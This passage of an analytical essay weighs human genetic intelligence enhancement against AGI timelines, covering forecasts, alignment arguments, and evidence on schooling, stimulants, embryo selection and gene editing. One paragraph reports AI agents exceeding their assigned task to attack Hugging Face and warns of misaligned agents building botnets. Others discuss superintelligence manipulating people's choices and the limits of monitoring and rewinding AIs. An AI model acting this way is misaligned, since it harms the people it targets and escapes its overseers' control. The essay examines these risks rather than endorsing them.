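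Yudkowsky and Soares worry more that an AI might care about slightly the wrong thing. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, they suppose that an AI spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. People who care about nature would probably still remove its worst parasites if they could, and an AI that liked humans might likewise want to alter the humans.

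This objection challenges the claim that life would be good. Nesov's view depends on that claim as much as on the claim that life would continue. He answers that a superintelligence would do the job as well as possible once it had decided to do it, but this assumes that the AI would choose the right job.

### Whose decisions they would be

In *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* (2024), Nesov disputes the idea that people in a world run by machines have already lost control of their lives, whatever share of matter they hold. He thinks a superintelligence could run the world and predict everything people did without making their decisions, just as physics doesn't make a person's decisions even though the person's body obeys its laws in every detail. Suppose the superintelligence shows a woman a formal proof that she will stay at home tomorrow. If she would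 respond by going out, the proof is wrong, so it can settle what she does only if she is someone who defers to proofs.

Commenters replied that the machine could steer her without showing her a proof, by working out which remark or apparent accident would lead her to the intended choice and then arranging it. One compared this to boiling a kettle, where whoever lights the gas controls the result without directing any individual molecule. Nesov answered that manipulation this thorough replaces the woman with someone else, so the decision is no longer hers.

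That answer requires some way to tell when a person is still herself, and Nesov proposes one in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (2025). He considers every life she might lead, except those in which something rewrites her brain or an extremely skilled swindler deceives her. What she would decide across the remaining lives, taken together, counts as her own decision. A superintelligence could carry out that decision but could not make it for her, because too much help would turn it into a different decision. The hard part is choosing which lives to leave out. Nesov would mostly base that on the choices she makes within the lives themselves, which is circular, and he has not shown that the process reaches an answer.

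A more ordinary objection is that people who can always defer to an AI may never develop the skills they need to choose freely, such as control over their urges. Nesov replies that he is arguing only against the idea that people must become unnecessary. He makes a reasonable case that human agency could survive, but that would still depend on an AI choosing not to manipulate people.

He counts the small share as a loss even if humanity keeps its agency, because a free decision to grow is of little use without the matter to grow with. He also expects a superintelligence to govern in any future that humanity survives, including one where humanity keeps most of the cosmic endowment. So for him, the main difference between the good future and the disappointing one is how much humanity gets. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly call it a tragedy on a cosmic scale for humanity to end up in a "terrarium".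 But Carl Shulman, who joined the discussion with Soares, thinks most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the cosmic endowment.

### Room to grow

Nesov agrees with Hänni that human minds have no natural stopping point, and he too wants to delay AGI, for as long as 1,000 years if necessary. They disagree about what would ultimately limit people. Hänni and Benson-Tilsen see the task as finding better ways to think and building better brains. In the future Nesov describes, superintelligence has already solved those problems, but people still cannot grow because the matter they would need belongs to someone else. A generation at +7 SD would change that outcome only if its members kept AIs from taking the matter or built AIs that would share it.

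A fixed share would also end Hänni's endless improvement. A finite amount of matter can hold only a finite number of different thoughts, so a mind confined to it must eventually stop or repeat itself, though perhaps not for an extremely long time. A larger share would raise this limit but not remove it, because the whole cosmic endowment is also finite.

It is less clear how much a larger share would raise the limit for any one mind. Nesov notes that a mind spread over several stars would have to wait years for its own signals. Even a share that is tiny compared with 4 billion galaxies could include a star, and because of the delay, matter beyond that star might add little to an individual mind, even if it allowed many more minds to exist.

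## The view that the human path is too slow and no safer

In a November 2025 essay, Beren Millidge argued against plans like Yudkowsky and Soares's. He expects enhanced people to arrive decades after AGI, and thinks we would have less reason to trust them than to trust a machine.

### Five technologies and a childhood

Millidge has in mind millions of enhanced people who transform science and the economy, which he calls the biosingularity. He thinks it would need five technologies:

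1. Eggs and sperm grown from other cells, because women can supply only a few eggs and extracting them is unpleasant and expensive.
2. Artificial wombs, because too few women would want to carry so many pregnancies.
3. Cheap and reliable sequencing of embryos, which is the closest to being ready.
4. Very large genome-wide association studies, the comparisons of many people's genomes on which polygenic scores rest.
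5. Editing that can change many places in a genome at once, so that the programme does not have to rely on selection alone.

Technicians would start with cells from a chosen group of people and make millions or billions of embryos. They would repeatedly edit, recombine and sequence these, keep the best, and bring them to term.

Millidge allows 15 to 30 years before anyone could enhance human intelligence on a large scale, since most of the technologies are at an early stage and regulators approve medical treatments slowly. The enhanced children would then need at least 20 years to grow up, because even prodigies have rarely made major contributions before their twenties, and some years after that to solve anything. He puts the total at 40 to 50 years or more, or until roughly 2065 to 2075. The upper figure is optimistic, because 30 years of development and a 20-year childhood already add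 up to 50 years before the new generation has done any work.

A smaller first generation might come sooner, because ordinary mothers could carry a few thousand children, and artificial wombs matter only if the aim is to produce people by the million. In the discussion under Benson-Tilsen's essay on human intelligence amplification and existential risk, *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), one participant guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within 5 to 10 years. Another guesses about 50 years, because scientists would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood before they tried anything stronger. Much of the gap between these guesses comes from how cautious each participant expects people to be with children. Nobody has proposed a way to shorten childhood by much. If all five technologies had been ready in 2026, the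 first enhanced people would have turned 20 in 2046.

Money is a smaller obstacle. Millidge starts from the present price of IVF and surrogacy, about $100,000 a child, and supposes that investors spend $1 trillion a year, which is the order of magnitude of spending on AI data centres:

$1,000,000,000,000 / $100,000 = 10 million people a year

That is about the number of babies born in China each year. He admits the price could be too low or too high. Making and sequencing millions of embryos would add to the cost of IVF, while automation and artificial wombs could remove the surgery and the surrogate's fee. The estimate also leaves out two decades of food, housing and schooling. But even at ten times the price, $1 trillion would pay for a million people a year, far more than Benson-Tilsen's plan seems to need.

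### When AGI might arrive

Millidge says people who work on AI would consider ten years, until 2035, a long wait for AGI. Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when the "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

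The next update from the AI Futures Project includes a method simple enough to check by hand. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, so the speed-up exceeds 1 by 1. He thinks this excess doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20, an excess of 19. The time required is

log₂(19/1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

or until about spring 2028. He treats a speed-up of only 1.04, from a study by the evaluation group METR, as roughly the lowest plausible value today. Starting from there, the same calculation gives about 44 months, which delays the result only until 2030. So the forecast depends less on the present speed-up than on whether the doubling continues, and much of the evidence for the doubling comes from surveys of Anthropic's own staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo's colleague Brendan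 Halstead gives the automated coder a 60 per cent chance by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives much later dates for a more demanding milestone. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If they did, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people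 with an excellent forecasting record, gave 2047.

The headline date is earlier than it would be without the condition. Someone who held all the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2065 at 0.80 × 0.75, or 60 per cent, and the chance would reach 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. Even on this slow forecast, AGI would probably arrive before Millidge's enhanced people began to contribute. But the 40 per cent chance that it would not is high enough to justify starting work on enhancement now.

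The panel may be underestimating how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the experts to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would take, that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed. This is evidence about the next few years, but weaker evidence about 2050. Forecasts also shift in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks a group of forecasters. Almost all of those who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, but all of those who did so between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

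### How much time people are asking for

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the leading advocate of slower AI development inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes that "an extra year or two" of alignment research before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. Millidge's timetable for human enhancement is 20 to 50 times as long.

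In practice, Amodei has committed to much less. In a second essay, published on 30 November 2026, he promised that Anthropic would wait at least 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called this hopelessly inadequate. A 40-year delay would require more than a thousand such waiting periods in a row.

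Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants a longer delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He expects this to require an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter than that. Such an agreement might allow time for enhancement, but its purpose would be to make superintelligent AI safe, and it could end long before any enhanced child grew up.

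Millidge's timetable is therefore a strong objection to anyone who hopes that enhancement will overtake AI without a ban. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose plan already includes a ban lasting decades. Millidge thinks the human path matters mainly if AI progress stalls or strict regulation holds it back. He also objects that neuroscience good enough to make enhanced people safe might show researchers how to build AGI or upload minds.

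### Whether enhanced people would be harder to align

Millidge also objects that enhanced people might not be trustworthy, a problem that more time would not solve. It is well known that people want power and status, that clever sociopaths can plan a betrayal, and that power tends to corrupt even decent people. A society that relied on millions of enhanced people for its science and industry would have to live with their decisions. Millidge compares what could be done to make them trustworthy with what developers can do to an AI.

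Developers can read much of an AI's reasoning without it noticing, either in the text it writes as it works or by decoding its internal signals. Brain scanners detect only crude signals from a person, who knows that the scanner is there. Developers also choose what an AI learns from, whereas children find their own sources and often reject what they recognise as propaganda. If an AI goes wrong, developers can pause it, return it to an earlier version, edit it and retrain it, but nobody can do any of this to a person. Millidge concludes that if people cannot align AI despite these advantages, they have no hope of aligning enhanced humans.

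That conclusion is too strong, because access to a system does not guarantee control over it. OpenAI had most of these advantages in 2026 when its agents went beyond their assigned task and attacked the company Hugging Face. Returning to an earlier version also works only while the developer holds every copy. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months misaligned agents could create persistent botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Restoring an old version in the laboratory would not shut one down. People also control each other without reading minds, through laws, contracts and reputation, which work partly because no one person is much more capable than everyone else combined.

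Character is harder to predict in people than in AIs. A breeder of trustworthy people would need to know in detail how genes affect character, and Millidge thinks this is at least as difficult as working out how training shapes an AI. Learning it would certainly be slower, because each experiment would mean creating a child and waiting about 20 years. Observing existing people would not be enough, because so few are at the far end of the scale.

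In *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, Hänni mainly replies that a good starting point removes the need for a complete theory of character. He assumes that a being's values depend fairly smoothly on how it is made, so a slightly modified human growing up in a slightly modified society would have slightly modified values. In his view, what people call good values are largely the values humans ended up with. He compares this to drawing a target around arrows that have already landed, so that the best way to hit it again is to shoot similar arrows in a similar way. He adds that most people strongly disapprove of killing and theft, and that human evolution included steps that made people kinder to strangers.

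This is a good argument for small changes. It is weaker for people at +7 SD, whom nobody has ever met. Ordinary human variation also casts some doubt on the assumption that small differences between minds produce small differences in behaviour. A sociopath's brain and upbringing may differ little from a neighbour's, compared with the range of all possible minds, yet the two can behave very differently. The same doubt applies more strongly to an AI, because it differs from a human far more than any enhanced person would.

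Hänni also gives more weight to upbringing and pace. People have always raised children, and voters could imagine a million Einsteins much more easily than a million AIs. Enhanced people would enter existing families, schools and professions, and would have reason to preserve them because they would still be useful. Hänni also expects the slow pace to help, which Millidge partly concedes, since people would have 10 to 20 years after the first enhanced children were born to observe them and prepare. But Millidge argues that slow change mostly allows people to correct the next generation. He asks whether anyone would execute the existing children or lock them up for life if a tenth of them turned out to be brilliant sociopaths.

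### Many different people or many copies

Millidge considers human variety a weakness because every enhanced person would have to turn out well, whereas developers need to align only one AI and can then copy it. Hänni considers it a strength because enhanced people would belong to different families and countries, and no single company would control them, so power would be less likely to become concentrated.

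If each of 10 million enhanced people independently had a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, about 100,000 of them would almost certainly be dangerous and the other 9.9 million would not. If one AI had a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous and its owner made 10 million copies, there would be a 99 per cent chance that none of the copies were dangerous and a 1 per cent chance that all of them were. The risks are quite different, even though the average number of dangerous minds is 100,000 in both cases.

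The 100,000 enhanced people are safer if seizing control takes a large coalition, because the trustworthy majority can stop the rest, but more dangerous if one brilliant person can release an engineered plague, since some of them might try. A commenter on Hänni's note is optimistic, arguing that if 1 per cent were psychopaths, the others could deal with them, and that even psychopaths would want someone to solve AI alignment because AI threatens them too.

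The two cases would differ less in practice. Clinics might all select embryos with the same polygenic score, and the children might attend the same few schools. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that an early group could become so close-knit that its members made the same mistakes and stopped noticing one another's. And companies could build several different AIs.

### Whether smarter people would reduce the risk from AI

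Even well-meaning people could increase the danger if many of them went to work for AI companies. Benson-Tilsen has examined both sides of this in a pair of essays. He intends to keep working on enhancement and says he does not believe all the arguments he lists against it. Both essays assume that AGI would kill everyone unless someone solved alignment first, so readers who doubt this will weigh the arguments differently.

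In the favourable essay, tsvibt makes other arguments besides the reversal test and the shortage of good ideas. Since alignment allows no second try, researchers would have to rely on theory, where he expects intelligence to help most. Smarter AI researchers would also more easily see the danger in what they were building. If many people who were obviously more able than today's AI leaders said that AGI must not be built, those leaders would find it harder to persuade themselves and their staff to continue. And if enhancement were available to everyone, it would strengthen the majority that wants rules as well as the minority that breaks them.

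*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives reasons to expect the opposite. AI development involves technical puzzles that gifted people enjoy and companies pay very well to solve. New ideas in the field combine easily, so many people can work in parallel, and experiments soon show what works. Alignment research has fewer useful experiments and depends more on patience, humility and judgement. Lawmaking depends on persuasion and negotiation, which take time however clever the participants are.

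Speeding up AGI and alignment research equally would not be enough either. Suppose that, at the present pace, AGI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 30. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, AGI would take 10 years and alignment 15. AGI would still come first, and lawmakers, whose work would hardly have sped up, would have half as long to act.

Enhancement may most speed up the kind of AI research that is hardest to police. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes large training runs, which need data centres that inspectors can find, from the search for fundamentally new ideas, which people can conduct on ordinary computers. He expects enhancement to speed up the search more because it depends more on ideas. This is a particular problem for a plan that combines enhancement with a ban, because enhancement could make the ban end sooner.

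The strength of the enhancement would also matter. He suggests that alignment benefits mainly from extremely able people, while AI development also benefits from moderately able ones. Weaker methods would probably come first and spread most widely, so enhancement could at first help AI development more than alignment, even if a later generation at +7 SD eventually reversed this.

The most telling evidence in the discussion is one commenter's observation that almost none of the people with an IQ above 145, about 11 million by the commenter's calculation, are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Another replies that the true number is lower because the world average is below 100, but even if it is one million, high intelligence has evidently not been enough to make people work on the problem. tsvibt's general reply to such objections is that if society directs its cleverest people towards dangerous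 work, changing that is itself a hard problem, and solving it may take more intelligence. This could be true, but it treats every failure of clever people as a reason for having more of them, so it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

### Facts and values

The dates, the cost, and whether greater intelligence changes what people want are all factual questions. Researchers could begin to study the last one now. One commenter on Hänni's note proposes checking whether the values of the most intelligent children shift in stranger ways than those of other children during puberty, when the mind changes a great deal.

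Millidge and Hänni also disagree about where human values come from. Millidge thinks they are mainly cultural and passed on through language, which is why language models already understand them well. But his example of the clever sociopath shows that someone can understand morality without caring about it. So evidence that an AI knows what people value does not yet show that it would act on those values.

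Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Most past societies would have disapproved of present-day values, and Millidge sees no reason to expect future humans to keep ours. He says that if we declare whatever future humans come to believe to be right, we could say the same about AIs. Hänni thinks it matters who does the changing, because people who change their minds through their own reflection may discover what they should have wanted all along, and handing the future to a new kind of mind skips that process. He says that if enhanced humans killed everyone else, it would be very bad, but the future would still be human, which he considers important. Someone who cares mainly about the welfare of whoever exists has little reason to agree.

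Controlling an AI by rewinding, editing and constantly monitoring it seems morally acceptable to Millidge's readers because the AI is a machine, but he notes that they may be wrong. If an AI's interests mattered as a person's do, much of its advantage in his comparison would come from doing things to it that nobody should do.

Waiting could also mean that people die of diseases AI would have cured. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, and at that rate some 2.4 billion would die during a 40-year delay. Nobody knows how many of them AI could save, and people who agreed on the number might still disagree about how much risk of extinction to accept to save them.

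## How far training, drugs and genes could raise human intelligence

Schooling has raised intelligence test scores more reliably than any drug or brain-training programme. The far larger gains that Benson-Tilsen hopes for depend on genetics, where most of the evidence so far comes from calculations rather than from following children to adulthood.

### Schooling

People who stay in education longer score higher on intelligence tests, but part of the reason is that high-scoring children tend to stay longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people, all from studies that tried to separate the effect of schooling from this selection. The answer depended on the method:

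| Method | Whom the researchers compared | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing for an earlier test | People with similar scores when young who then had more or less education | 1.2 |
| Changes in the law | People who left school before and after a government made pupils stay longer | 2.1 |
| Cut-off dates for starting school | Children of nearly the same age in different school years | 5.2 |

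The 5.2-point figure is weak evidence of lasting gains. The children were about ten when they took the tests, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that followed them into adulthood. Children also gained more on tests that covered what schools teach, such as arithmetic, than on the rest (6.2 points versus 3.8).

Changes in the law give better evidence, because governments rather than pupils decided who stayed on. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. According to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, the timing was essentially random, and the scores of more than 100,000 men on a military test at 19 imply a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob pooled studies of this kind, in which people took the tests at an average age of 48, and found no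 sign that the effect faded. But such laws affect only people who would otherwise have left early, so the result may not apply to someone deciding whether to take a doctorate. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* reports a similar figure, about 2.4 points a year, using inherited differences as a rough substitute for a randomised trial.

University probably adds less. Researchers usually compare adults who had the same score as children, but a childhood test measures ability imperfectly. Of two people with the same score at ten, the more able one is more likely to go to university, so part of the difference later attributed to university already existed. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024) corrected for this in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, using data on British people born in 1970. They also allowed for the crudeness of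 the adult test, which had only 23 possible scores. They estimated a gain of 0.4 points for each year of higher education, compared with about 1 point in earlier studies.

Nobody has established whether the gains from school keep adding up year after year, or whether they reflect general intelligence or narrower skills. Even if every extra year added two points, an average person would need more than 50 extra years of school to gain 105 points, or seven SDs.

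### The rise in scores over the twentieth century

Average scores also rose for most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. Publishers regularly reset the average to 100, so the rise appears only when people take an old test and beat the old average. In 2015 the psychologists Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found a gain of about 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013. That is nearly two SDs in a century, much too fast for genetic change to explain. Longer schooling, better nutrition and less disease probably all contributed.

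Flynn thought it absurd to take the trend at face value, because that would mean the average person in 1909 had an IQ of about 70 by modern standards, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. He argued that modern life had taught people to classify things and reason about abstractions in the way the tests reward. The pattern of gains supports his explanation, since scores on unfamiliar reasoning problems rose about twice as fast as scores on vocabulary and general knowledge.

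In several rich countries the rise in test scores has stopped or reversed. The Norwegian economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported in 2018 that conscripts' scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later. They found the same rise and fall between brothers, so changes in which families had children cannot explain it.

A population's environment can therefore change its average score substantially. But much of the gain probably came from removing disadvantages, and people who are already well fed and well taught cannot get that benefit again.

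### Memory training and stimulants

In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that training working memory, the ability to hold things in mind while using them, improved performance on reasoning tests. Their volunteers watched a moving square while listening to a series of letters, and had to say whether the square's position or the letter matched the one a few steps earlier. But the control group did no training, so the trained volunteers may have tried harder because they expected to improve.

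In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 publications on such training. People became better at the tasks they practised and at very similar ones, but showed no convincing gain in reasoning over control groups that had also done something demanding.

Stimulants do slightly better. In a 2020 review of trials in healthy adults, Carl Roberts and colleagues found an average improvement of 0.21 SD from methylphenidate (Ritalin) and 0.12 SD from modafinil, a drug for excessive sleepiness. These gains would be about three and two points on an IQ scale, but most of the trials tested memory, attention and self-control, not general intelligence.

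In 2023, Bowman and colleagues tested drugs on a harder kind of problem. They gave 40 healthy adults methylphenidate, modafinil, dexamphetamine and a placebo on different days, without telling them which they were taking. The volunteers had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a knapsack's weight limit. This is difficult because the best set may leave out the most valuable item. On the drugs, people spent longer and moved more items in and out, but the sets they chose were worth less. Many of those who did better than average on the placebo did worse than average on methylphenidate. The results suggest that people on these drugs can put in more effort but think less well, though the experiment was small and tested single doses on one kind of task.

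### What a polygenic score predicts

Studies of twins and families usually attribute 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in IQ to genetic differences. This percentage, called the heritability, describes differences between people in a particular population and cannot be used to work out how much of one person's IQ comes from genes.

From the genomes and test scores of hundreds of thousands of people, geneticists can work out a polygenic score for anyone whose DNA they have:

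score = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + *β*₃*x*₃ + ...

where each *x* is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and each *β* is the estimated effect of one copy. If the score explains 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, its correlation with IQ is the square root of 0.12, or 0.346. Someone whose score is one SD above average will then have an IQ about five points above average, give or take a great deal.

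Estimates of how much of the variation in intelligence the scores explain differ. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a score that explained 4.3 per cent in a group of 919 young Greek men. Benson-Tilsen cites a score that explains more than 12 per cent. Larger samples increase the share explained. For educational attainment, a closely related trait, it rose from 3.2 to 11 per cent when the sample grew from about 300,000 people to 1.1 million.

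But scores built from larger samples of the same kind will not reach 60 to 80 per cent, because most such studies look only at common variants. Karavani and colleagues cite a family study that attributes more than half of the variation in cognitive ability to rare variants. The scores are also much less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from the original sample's, a serious drawback for a method meant to serve everyone.

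Parents who carry genetic variants associated with education also tend to provide homes that encourage it, so part of a polygenic score's accuracy comes from differences between homes. That part doesn't help in choosing between a couple's embryos, which would all grow up in the same home.

### Choosing the best of ten embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in the laboratory. A clinic can take a few cells from each embryo, calculate the scores and transfer the embryo with the highest. For ten embryos and a score that explains 12 per cent of the variation, the average gain is

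1.54 × 0.346 × 0.707 × 15 ≈ 5.7 IQ points

The best of ten random draws from a normal curve is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean. The score's correlation with IQ is 0.346, and full siblings vary genetically only about 0.707 times as much as unrelated people. Multiplying these three numbers by 15, the number of IQ points in one SD, gives a gain of about 5.7 points. If a quarter of the score's apparent effect came from the home, the gain would fall to about 4.2 points.

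Karavani and colleagues simulated embryos by combining the real genomes of pairs of adults. They estimated a gain of 3 points from ten embryos, or 2.5 from the five that a typical round of IVF produces. Extra embryos help surprisingly little. They estimated that 1,000 would give only 1.7 times the gain from ten, and even an exact calculation of the average highest value from a normal distribution gives only 2.1 times.

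The result for any one couple would be much less certain than the averages suggest. Karavani and colleagues give the example of a couple of average ability and a genetic score that explains 15 per cent of the variation in IQ. Without selection, their child's IQ would probably fall between 73 and 127. If they chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos, and if information about the parents supplied everything else that genes can predict, the range would be 88 to 125. The child would still have about a one in four chance of a below-average IQ.

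They also tested the idea on height, for which scores are far more accurate, in 28 real families with an average of almost ten adult children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five.

Parents would probably want to select for health as well, which would reduce the gain in IQ. Selecting for four unrelated traits of equal importance produces half the gain in each than selecting for it alone would. Some traits also conflict. The variants that raise IQ are associated with a higher risk of autism and anorexia, although they are associated with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders.

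Couples can already buy this kind of screening. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) names a girl called Aurea as the first child born after it. In 2024, The Guardian reported that the American company Heliospect Genomics was charging up to $50,000 to screen 100 embryos and saying that choosing the best of ten for IQ would add more than six points on average. By the calculation above, a gain that large would require a score that explained at least 13.5 per cent of the variation in IQ between people and worked equally well between siblings. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* also gives a figure of six points, but as the most that an ideal score of the present type could achieve, and puts the accuracy of existing IQ scores at 4.9 per cent.

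The best way to check a company's figure would be for outside researchers to test its score on adult siblings. According to *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, embryo screening is still experimental, and most of the data come from models rather than from what happened to the children. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that professional societies have warned clinics that the screening is not ready for use.

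### Repeating the selection

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom proposed a way to get much larger gains. Scientists would choose the best embryos, grow stem cells from them, turn these into eggs and sperm, and combine those to make new embryos. Repeating this in the laboratory would compress many generations of breeding into a few years. They estimated that choosing one embryo in ten would add 11.5 IQ points, and that five rounds could add at most 65 points and ten rounds at most 130. The actual gains from repeated rounds would be below these limits because each round uses up some of the useful genetic variation.

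Their estimates assume a much better score than anyone has. Choosing the best of ten adds 11.5 points only if the score explains about half of the variation in IQ. With a score that explains 12 per cent, ten rounds would add at most about 57 points, even if selection used up none of the variation.

Benson-Tilsen does a similar calculation in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* for a hypothetical cell made to have a polygenic score ten SDs above average. He multiplies ten by a correlation of about one third to get 3.3 SDs of IQ, or 50 points. The table applies the same reasoning to scores of different accuracy. The middle row is slightly above his 50 because he rounded the correlation down.

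| Variation in IQ the score explains | Best of ten embryos | A genome 10 SDs above the average score | Selection needed for +7 SD in IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 points | 34 points | 31 SDs |
| 12% | 5.7 points | 52 points | 20 SDs |
| 50% | 11.5 points | 106 points | 10 SDs |

By this arithmetic, Benson-Tilsen's example gets only about halfway to his goal of +7 SD. Reaching it with the score he uses would take twice as much selection, so the goal depends heavily on better scores.

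A genome that scores ten SDs above average should occur about once in 10^23 people, so no clinic could find one by searching. Scientists would have to assemble it from parts. Ten people have 20 copies of each numbered chromosome between them. If scientists could put the best two copies of every chromosome into one cell, its score would be more than ten SDs above average. This calculation assumes that the variants are spread evenly along the chromosomes. With only a couple's chromosomes, taking each parent's better copy of every chromosome would give about 3.6 SDs, or 19 IQ points with the 12 per cent score.

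Nobody can yet assemble human cells this way. Benson-Tilsen also suggests making cells in a dish go through meiosis, the process that shuffles and halves the chromosomes to produce eggs and sperm, and keeping the best results each time. He thinks this could provide more than ten SDs of selection in a few months for very roughly $100,000, if someone learns how to do it.

Scientists have made progress towards making human eggs, but less towards making them in large numbers. In 2025, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and induced them to discard half of their chromosomes. About 9 per cent of the 82 eggs the team fertilised developed for six days, and these had abnormal chromosomes. The method also uses up a donated egg each time, so even a perfected version would not supply the large numbers of eggs that repeated selection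 needs.

### Editing the variants directly

Gene editing would avoid the need for a large supply of embryos. Visscher and colleagues calculate that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to change a trait by one standard deviation through selection alone. They expect that in about 30 years it will be possible to edit tens or hundreds of variants in an embryo. Their model covers diseases and measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol, not intelligence.

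Ten edits are predicted to reduce the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and five to lower LDL cholesterol by about five SDs. These predictions depend on uncommon variants that give strong protection. Geneticists have found no comparable variants for IQ. Visscher and colleagues say that a single variant usually changes a trait by less than about 1 per cent of an SD. At that rate, a gain of seven SDs would require at least 700 edits, each to a variant that actually affects intelligence.

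Finding those variants is harder than calculating a score. Neighbouring stretches of DNA usually pass from parent to child together, so a variant with no effect on IQ can predict it just because it sits beside one that matters. Embryo selection still works because the chosen embryo inherits both, but editing only the variant with no effect would not change IQ. If 30 per cent of the variants chosen for editing affected IQ, making 700 useful changes would require more than 2,300 edits.

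Accuracy would matter more as the number of edits grew. If each edit had a 99 per cent chance of going perfectly, fewer than one embryo in 1,000 would come through 700 edits without a fault. At 99.9 per cent, about half would. Technicians could sequence the embryos and discard any with damage they recognised.

In *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a reply that Nature published alongside the model, Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell accept that the mathematics shows a theoretical reduction in disease, but argue that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. Visscher and colleagues list many of the same problems, including that editing may alter the wrong part of the genome and that a variant that protects against one disease may increase the risk of another.

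Laboratory work supports this caution. Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, on one-cell human embryos and followed them for six or seven days. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reports that every edit succeeded in some experiments, but that the editing sometimes caused unpredictable changes and is not safe for clinical use. News outlets had written of its "startling precision" before other scientists reviewed the work, and The Hastings Center's *Off Target* criticises both the outlets and the team for this. Still, base editing may be an advance on earlier attempts, which often damaged whole chromosomes.

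Editing an adult's brain would be harder still. Benson-Tilsen's ceiling of two or three SDs, or 30 to 45 points, is an optimistic guess. Geneticists estimate each variant's effect from people who carried it from conception, so the estimates do not show what the variant would do in a brain that had already developed without it. An adult's brain also has about 86 billion neurons, whereas an embryo editor has to change only one cell.

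### Whether the predictions would hold

The physicist Stephen Hsu has argued that human genomes contain enough variation for IQs far beyond any yet seen. In a 2014 article, *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, he put the theoretical maximum at about 100 SDs above the average, or an IQ of more than 1,000. A simple version of the sum shows where such numbers come from. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect IQ equally and that each has a helpful and an unhelpful form, both equally common. People have two copies of each, so the average person carries 10,000 helpful copies out of a possible 20,000. The SD is

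√(20,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 71 copies

A person with all 20,000 would be 10,000/71, or about 141, SDs above average.

The sum shows that useful variants are unlikely to run out soon, but it is not a forecast, because the same reasoning gives an absurd answer for height. Visscher and colleagues report that a score built from about 12,000 places in the genome has an SD of about 4 centimetres. If these places all had equal effects and equally common forms, the tallest possible person would be about 155 SDs, or six metres, taller than average. The heart and bones would fail long before that. Extra variants must stop adding to height at some point, and the same is presumably true of intelligence, though nobody knows at what point.

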